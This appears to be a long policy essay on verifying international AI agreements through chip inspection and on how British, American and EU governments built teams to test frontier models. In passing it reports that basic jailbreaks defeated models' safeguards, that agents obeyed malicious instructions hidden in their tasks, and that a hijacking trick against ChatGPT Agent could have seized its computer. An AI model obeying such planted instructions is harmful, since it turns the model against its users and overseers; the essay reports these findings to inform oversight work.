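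The inspector cannot learn from a fingerprint alone how the weights were produced, so the developer must keep a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. At first the inspector gets only hashes of these. To check them, the two sides use a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that they both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript onto the cluster, which confirms that it matches the hashes.

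The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs only the steps between them, because re-running all the training would take as much compute as the original run. If the result is close to the second checkpoint, the transcript is probably genuine. It won't match exactly, because hardware noise makes even identical runs differ. The inspector can then run agreed programs on the transcript, for example to add up the compute or to look for hacking code in the training data, and only the verdict leaves the cluster.

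The developer might also tamper with the chips. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but most attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. Developers who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

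A random sample of chips is only reliable if the list it is drawn from is complete. Shavit proposes a directory of every specialised AI chip and its owner. An international group would add each chip at the factory and update the directory whenever a chip changed hands. This looked feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

Shavit also considers how developers might cheat. A developer might report one long training run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, he proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so that inspectors can recompute them. A developer might also invent a false transcript to fit a snapshot. To make this harder, he suggests that the developer log a hash of its planned data and settings before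 training begins, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

Suppose 1% of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden training run. A chip picked at random misses the evidence with probability 0.99, so *n* chips all miss it with probability 0.99^*n*. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For that to reach 90%:

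*n* = ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 ≈ 229.1

The inspectors must therefore check 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence. They would need 459 for a 99% chance and only 69 for a 50% chance. The total number of chips isn't in the formula, so 230 is enough even for a company with a million chips. The share of chips that hold evidence matters far more. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the inspectors would need to check 2,302 chips for the same 90% chance.

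In practice, some chips used in a run may not have taken a snapshot of it, so inspectors have to check slightly more chips. Take the hypothetical company of the last section, which trained its model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and suppose it owns a million chips. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or 95%. The share of chips with a snapshot of the run is then 0.95%, and the inspectors need to check 242 chips. Now suppose the rule forbids any run more than half as large as this one. Only snapshots from the last 15 days would prove a violation, because the company could have stopped before then. Only 78% of the chips used would have such a snapshot, so the inspectors would need to check 296 chips.

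Shavit's formula combines these steps and suggests that rules on very large runs are easier to enforce. He calculates how many inspections a year an owner of 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 would need to undergo for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take 771 inspections, and one slightly above the American figure of 10^26 would take 60. A run the size of GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take more than 24,000, equal to nearly a quarter of the number of chips.

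Several companies could split a training run, on their own or at a government's direction, so that each used only a tiny share of its chips. Inspectors could respond by treating all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimates that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Doubling the number of chips to 20 million would double the number of inspectors needed.

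### What the design left open

The arithmetic assumes that inspecting a chip used in a violation would expose the developer, which depends on components that nobody had built. Shavit knew of no provably secure way to check a training transcript. Researchers had already found ways to fool the existing method of re-running segments, and a determined state might use twice the original compute to produce a convincing fake. Logging the data in advance also doesn't easily work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training. Developers rely on reinforcement learning far more now than they did in 2023, so this problem has probably grown.

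AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware can't easily detect which job is running. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. Shavit also worries about the burden on developers, who would accept a scheme that added 1% to the cost of training much more readily than one that added 20%.

Delay does more damage here than in testing. AI safety institutes could go back and measure models released before the institutes existed, but engineers can't always add a security feature to a chip that has left the factory. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the features the scheme needs, and some of their owners may be impossible to trace. Every later generation that ships without these features adds to the stock that inspectors can't rely on. Old chips matter less as faster ones replace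 them, so the damage is partly temporary.

### What is ready and what needs years

Three groups surveyed the possible methods between late 2024 and mid-2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, in effect examines how the United States and China could check each other. Its fastest option is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. That could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Nearly all the other methods would need years of research first.

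Another of their ideas, which could come sooner than most, is a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips that chip works with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A chatbot's answers are small enough to pass through the slow link, but the corrections that chips exchange while training a large model are too big. The chips could therefore serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The method requires physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors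 would never see any code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These need relatively little preparation, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it or lies unconvincingly. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

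Partial progress may not help much, because an inspector has to confirm that the declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rule, that the known chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden chips. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. For example, even perfect transcripts of the declared work would not reveal a secret data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assessed whether whole agreements could be verified, rather than assessing individual methods. It concluded that governments could already verify that partners were using pooled AI resources for a shared purpose. They could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers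 confidential computing, a feature of newer AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on data neither wants to reveal. He writes that it is probably good enough for a start on commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets against a serious attempt by the United States or China to obtain them.

| Method or goal | Could governments use it now? | What it still needs |
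|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Yes, with little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | People willing to talk |
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Yes (Scher and Thiergart) | Permission to enter |
| Confidential computing on commercial models | Yes, as a start (Harack) | Much stronger security before states trust it with their secrets |
| Secure processor fitted to existing chips | No | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
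| Rules on computation in data centres | No | Five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons | Barely | Still limited after five years (Harack and colleagues) |

The estimates are expert judgements, and the three groups were not independent. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. All three groups agree that people can start work before the machines are ready, which makes the general finding more useful than any single estimate in years.

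Some of the engineering has started. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a demonstration with AISI and Anthropic in which each party could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. Keeping the data private protects the tester as well as the company, because a test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon itself contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

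Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that re-runs AI workloads on a rack of Nvidia chips and taps the network between them. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm with an interest in selling such equipment. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to break verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both trials are small, whereas Baker and colleagues designed for clusters of thousands of chips that run for months and whose owner may want to deceive the inspector.

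Verification therefore lags behind both model testing and compute counting. The first full design came out in 2023, and companies were still building pilots in 2026. Some of the delay was avoidable, since cryptographers had been working on the underlying techniques for decades, and the 2020 report led by Brundage and Avin had recommended chip security features and precise measurement of compute. But Baker and colleagues count only a handful of papers on verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. They also note that policymakers paid little attention to large-scale AI before 2023, so a researcher who wanted to build secure processors in 2020 would have struggled to find a buyer.

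### The demand in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a prominent group of potential users of compliance-checking methods came forward. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The number of signatures later reached 1,224. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that strongly endorses the request, stresses that it concerns preparation and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

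The need for an international effort comes from competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but would lose ground if they slowed down alone. Each might accept a limit that bound everyone, but would still fall behind if a rival secretly broke it. The US government could already restrain American companies without new technology. Earlier that year, as Fortune recounts, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the government couldn't confirm that a Chinese company was keeping to the same limit.

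The signatories were asking for tools that, according to the surveys, were still years away. If governments had begun in July 2025 the serious effort that Harack and colleagues described, five years would have taken them to 2030. Meanwhile, the companies were worried that AI systems would automate AI research within a few years. In that sense the methods came too late, although a limited agreement could still use inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers.

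It is much less clear that a lack of tools for checking compliance prevented regulation. After the November midterm elections, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted President Trump's strong opposition to pacing frontier AI development or to any binding AI regulation. He saw no supermajority in Congress to override a veto of rules strong enough to slow development. A perfect verification system wouldn't have created that supermajority by itself, though it might have weakened the argument that China would ignore any limit.

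Talks between the two governments have so far required little verification. After the September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to continue what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says each country would first need rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do so. Because the channel relies on each side to report incidents voluntarily, it can help with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's network, but it can't expose a secret training run.

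On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore what verification could and couldn't do for them. Four days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain weakest for military uses, so this promise may depend on trust for a long time.

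### Lessons from arms control

Supporters of early work on verification often cite the end of the Cold War. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The monitoring included sensors at missile factories. Scher and Thiergart also say that verification has helped bring about agreements, but both teams cite the same 2017 article by Toivanen, so together they provide only one piece of historical evidence.

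Shavit writes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties because it gained certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Amodo's models are Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The 1988 experiment is perhaps the best precedent for AI, because the two sides tested their instruments together before either had to rely on them.

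Treaties also depend on what governments are willing to show. Baker and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, write that verification has had to avoid leaks that endanger a country's security. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a military data centre complies with the rules may also see enough to help attack it. Tools that reveal less, as a trusted cluster would, can ease the problem.

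The claim that engineers' perfectionism delayed talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty comes from a history by Richard Burns. This is one historian's reading of one negotiation, and the treaty's opponents would no doubt have found other objections. But Shavit similarly concludes from arms control that the strictest possible verification may have limited value, because it can make countries less likely to comply.

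In the sampling example, a 99% chance of catching a violation requires checking twice as many chips as a 90% chance. Choosing between them is a political decision, as is choosing the error rate for watermarks. A government that expects a violation to go on for months might accept a 50% chance of catching it at each monthly inspection, since six independent inspections would miss it less than 2% of the time. It would want much better odds if it feared a single decisive training run.

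Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. If officials wait for finished tools before deciding what they want to verify, the engineers will have to guess. Burns's account suggests that the engineers may then aim for a higher standard than any treaty requires. Scher and Thiergart offer a way to start sooner, using access to make up for missing technology. Two governments that agreed to admit inspectors could begin by counting chips and add the secure processors when they are ready.

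## How did governments build technical staff after 2023?

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his doctorate in April to join. These figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the department. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined in June as the taskforce's chair, to build a group that could test frontier models for the government.

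Hogarth had a reason to stress the low starting point, since he was reporting on his own progress. His figure also covers only DSIT, so it leaves out any specialists in the intelligence agencies and a data science team at 10 Downing Street that helped the taskforce get computing power. But DSIT was responsible for AI policy, and one researcher could not have tested models from several companies at once.

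The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act predated the debate on general-purpose models, so the Commission had little reason to hire model testers. The United States had a respected measurement agency, NIST, but no unit for testing frontier models until the Biden administration announced one in November 2023.

Hiring technical staff solves only part of the problem. Testers can't do much if companies won't give them access to the models, and their findings are less useful if a minister or a company can suppress them. Even a sound, published finding may not change any decisions.

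### From one researcher to an institute

Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the taskforce said its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which all do technical safety research. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley center, was the lead author of the 2015 research priorities. Yarin Gal, head of a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, whose Cambridge group studied deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research. Paul Christiano joined an advisory board that also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

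Technical safety researchers were therefore willing to work for a government, and some could start within weeks. But the taskforce had recruiting advantages that few regulators have. The Prime Minister backed it personally, the first AI Safety Summit was two months away, and Hogarth wanted to give researchers the same resources for safety work as a leading AI company would.

The taskforce also gained expertise through partnerships. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4, agreed to help assess risks just beyond the frontier of AI at the time. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the overlap between AI and cyberattacks, under a specialist who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways to govern new technology, joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects.

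According to *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), by the end of October the research team had tripled, its combined experience had reached 150 years, and it had 11 partner organisations. Combined experience had also tripled, so the later recruits were probably about as experienced as the first ones. The 150-year total is not enough to infer this, because ten people with 15 years each and fifty people with three years each add up to the same number.

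In November 2023, during the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024), the institute had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By 2025 it counted more than 100 technical staff. It had also announced an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit people who would not move to London, and released its model evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

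The AI Security Institute's leaders came from both AI safety research and AI governance. Geoffrey Irving, one of the research directors, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had studied AI governance at Oxford and led governance work at OpenAI before she joined the government in October 2023. She stepped back from that post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An institute that depends on a few people who know both technology and policy is vulnerable to such changes.

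On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit but did not interrupt its testing work.

The institute's budget kept growing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Based on American press figures, the institute appears to have already had roughly $80 million (about £60 million) a year. The new money would raise its annual budget by about two thirds if the government spread it over three years, as it plans to do with a grant to its AI Economics Institute.

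techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the increase, which the trade association had asked for, and called the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". Technology companies may find a tester easier to like when it has no power to fine them.

### What the British testers found

The institute published its first test results in May 2024, from April tests of publicly available models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. Some models could supply knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses. Even basic jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards.

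Later work tracked trends across many models, including the shortening doubling time for cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

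If the gap is four months, a government that asks a company to restrict a dangerous model may gain only four months before criminals can download a comparable one and remove its safeguards. The finding concerns cyber tasks, so the delay could be longer or shorter for biological weapons.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds the next one. The government published the letter the next day. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the institute thinks that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

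Part of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic reported that in August its Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of its research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher managed nearly six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure means that AI had taken over research. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, and more agent work does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

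The institute also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and a mistake they miss could affect the next generation of models. But the institute acknowledged that progress could slow if computing power or training data runs short, or if AI systems can't interpret ambiguous results. It also noted that many of the statistics were the developers' own estimates.

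### One American institute, three names

The American institute began within NIST and attracted some of the same people. Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine major models before and after release, and it soon tested some of them with the British institute.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work five months earlier. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name doesn't mean that the center studies only systems smarter than people.

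NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, applies the term to the agency's testing, guidelines and standards. The day before that update, the White House presented an executive order on super intelligence and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with those companies instead of regulating them.

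Changes of leadership probably did more damage than changes of name. In April 2026 a new CAISI director lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, and the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running CAISI as well.

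The U.S. center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If an experienced researcher costs $400,000 a year, including office space and administration, the whole budget would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computing power, outside contractors or the human baselines that good tests require. The United States hosts most of the leading AI companies, so the center has more models to examine than one would expect from its budget.

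In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing such reports. That November, the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the center.

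The staff may still be testing models and briefing officials in private. Some findings, such as a working method for bypassing a company's safeguards, ought to stay private until the company has fixed the problem. But outsiders can't check unpublished work, and researchers who might join or fund the center can't judge its quality.

### Europe's legal powers

Of the three, only the EU has given its officials a legal right to inspect general-purpose models. The Commission created the European AI Office in 2024 and said it would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrators. That total isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff, because the office also needs people to draft guidance, handle complaints, support European AI companies and defend fines in court.

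The European Commission has tried to make up for its shortage of technical staff with outside experts. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, including risk modelling and tests for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A pool of experts at its science service, the Joint Research Centre, advised on training compute. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission's rules limit to 60 members.

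If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then open an evaluation, request access to the model's API or source code, and appoint independent experts to test the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

An expert panel suits a body that can't recruit enough specialists as permanent officials, since a professor can serve without leaving a university. But panel members work on AI Act questions part-time, while a company's safety team works on its own model every day. Permanent staff still have to choose the right experts and recognise when a contractor delivers a poor test.

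By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. An inspection, a developer's reply and a legal decision could easily take longer than that, so it is too early to judge how well the office's staff use those powers.

### The international network

The institutes began to cooperate before most of them were fully staffed. After 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible. Britain also announced a partnership with Canada that included staff exchanges. Hogarth wanted a wider network so that governments could divide the work and companies would not face a different test in every country.

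The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In an early joint exercise, its testers found that small differences in method could change the results for the same model. This was a reason to write common guidance, which did not appear until July 2026.

The network relies on its members' staff and on whatever access companies give them. It can spread good methods to countries with small teams but can't compel anyone to use them.

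### What the testers get to see

By September 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the British taskforce "deep model access", meaning that government researchers would be able to do more than type questions into a public chatbot. By May 2024, the institute that succeeded the taskforce had tested at least one frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from leading companies. It has since expanded its cooperation with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement.

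Access that companies give voluntarily can shrink when politics changes, as AISI found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The American center is better placed because the administration has given it a role in its framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. But a tester with 25 paid staff may not have time to use the access it gets. The Commission can legally demand access, but only to models the Act covers, and it may need technical staff to know what to ask for.

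AISI's letter again raised the problem that companies use models internally for months before any release test, and added that they may never release some of these models. If such a model helps build the next one, a government would learn about the riskiest stage of development only afterwards.

Many governments also lack a way to test what AI agents do after release. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process even for simple jobs. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way. Finding it requires a record of every step, which usually only the company or the customer holds.

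### Who the testers answer to

None of these bodies is as independent as a court or a central bank. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so ministers answer to Parliament for its work and the department's most senior official answers for its spending. As chair, Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. Staff must follow the department's conflict-of-interest rules, and further rules apply to jobs they take after leaving.

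These arrangements protect public money better than they protect the institute's freedom to report unwelcome findings. Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. The AI minister thanked her both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages investment in data centres. Her two jobs gave the institute's testers an unusually direct route to the Prime Minister, but they also meant that one person was responsible for measuring the risks of an industry while advising a government that wanted to attract it.

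Dependence on companies may be a greater concern. AISI needs their permission to test unreleased models, and the letter of November 2026 relied partly on their figures. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government is setting up to detect and monitor biological threats. If AISI found a fault in either company's models, ministers would be criticising a supplier that another government project depended on.

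In the United States, critics worry that higher levels of government will influence the center. On 12 October 2026 CNA carried a Reuters report, based on an article in The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help run the center.

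A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts are consistent, but both come from anonymous sources.

Some of the people the Associated Press describes think being closer to the White House would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials would soften or withhold findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security. He argues that this could keep decisions secret while risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights get less attention.

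Halting publication of the reports makes this harder to resolve. If the center published a schedule of tests, a missing or altered result would be easier to notice. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A car maker can't easily persuade the agency to hide a bad score when buyers expect to see one for every model.

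European officials face a similar but milder conflict, because the Commission wants to develop a European AI industry as well as enforce the Act. Independent experts on the scientific panel can send an alert without a commissioner's request, but the Commission still decides whether to investigate or impose a fine.

### Did the findings change any decisions?

The clearest changes have been inside companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against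 biological misuse.

The same month, Anthropic said that British and American testing had exposed flaws in its safeguards, one of which led it to restructure the system instead of just patching it. These are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in appearing cooperative, but they described specific faults and repairs. A government tester with skilled staff and good access can therefore make a product safer without any new law.

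The effect of testing on government policy is harder to trace. On 30 November 2026 Burnham quoted AISI's letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the Prime Minister. The institute had written that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but that this was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's judgement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

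Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and committed Britain to seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The compact's four guardrails concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Britain will offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

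In 2023 the government was hiring its second frontier AI researcher. Three years later, Prime Minister Burnham based a foreign policy initiative partly on advice from the government's own testers. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he was responding to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI had assisted. The extra £120 million for the institute came before the letter.

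So far Burnham's promises put few obligations on AI developers. AISI planned to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management, and Burnham asked companies to cooperate with them. The bill he promised to pass concerns the security of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. An institute set up to inform ministers could struggle to also act as a regulator. Companies might share less with testers who could also fine them, although a legal right to test would make the institute less dependent on their goodwill.

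The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Investigators will need many of the same skills as testers, so the new unit may compete with AISI for staff.

The main decisions in Washington have moved away from the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISSI). On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also aimed to have independent committees of their boards review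 compliance by 31 January 2027, and none of the reported milestones gives CAISSI a task.

Before that meeting, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had asked what part government testing was meant to play if companies hired their own evaluators. One possible answer is that the center could check the auditors' work, for example by repeating a sample of their tests. With 25 researchers, it might manage a few such checks a year if the companies gave it access to the same models.

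The best example of technical advice changing a legal duty is the Commission's tenfold increase in its draft compute threshold for general-purpose models, though the change was based on modest analysis rather than a laboratory test. As a result, developers of models between the old and new thresholds would normally be exempt from the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

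## Did the separation cause the shortage, and was it costly?

Whether the separation caused the shortage depends on what would have happened without it. A government gets a technical expert only if it has money for the post, someone suitable wants the job, and it hires that person before another employer does. Closer contact between technical and policy researchers could have increased the number of suitable candidates, but it would have done little to raise budgets or speed up hiring. The separation can therefore explain the shortage only to the extent that governments lacked suitable candidates, rather than money or the ability to hire quickly.

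### Where new doctorates go

Reuel and colleagues based their worry about staffing on a 2017 source, in which under 1% of new American AI PhDs went into government. The share had risen to 1.96% by 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), which uses the Computing Research Association's annual survey of the United States and Canada. Another 31.59% went into academia and 62.75% into industry. The underlying counts imply that only nine of about 459 new AI PhDs chose government. The number has not reached ten in any year since 2012.

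American figures for computer science as a whole look similar. *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, a table from the federal science statistics agency NCSES, shows that 1.8% of new computer science PhDs with definite jobs in 2024 were going into government (about 15 of roughly 850). If something specific to AI had kept people out of government, we would expect a smaller share of AI graduates than of other computer scientists to go there, but the shares look similar.

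The timing also counts against the separation as the cause. According to Stanford HAI, less than 5% of new AI PhDs went into government each year from 2010 to 2024, and the first of the founding agendas came out at the end of 2014. The separation can't explain a pattern that is older than most AI safety research. The figures cover AI graduates in general, most of whom have never worked on safety, and they leave out people who join government mid-career, as several of the first British recruits did.

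Companies can't have taken many AI experts from government, which had few to lose, although industry hiring is the usual explanation for the shortage. They mostly competed with universities. Fortune (2025) reported that 70% of American graduates with AI-relevant PhDs, a broader group that includes mathematicians, took private-sector jobs in 2023, a far larger share than two decades earlier. Universities have done better lately. The annual number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and nearly all of the increase went into academia. That may help governments a little by enlarging the supply of part-time advisers.

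### Pay and slow hiring

Reuel and colleagues name lower public salaries as one cost of moving into government, and suggest that governments address the difference. Others think pay gets too much of the blame. At a conference in Washington on 9 November 2026, covered by MeriTalk, Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project said that about 11,000 technologists had told her organisation they were interested in government work. She suggested that public managers ask whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. Recruitment and security checks often take so long that the candidate accepts another job first.

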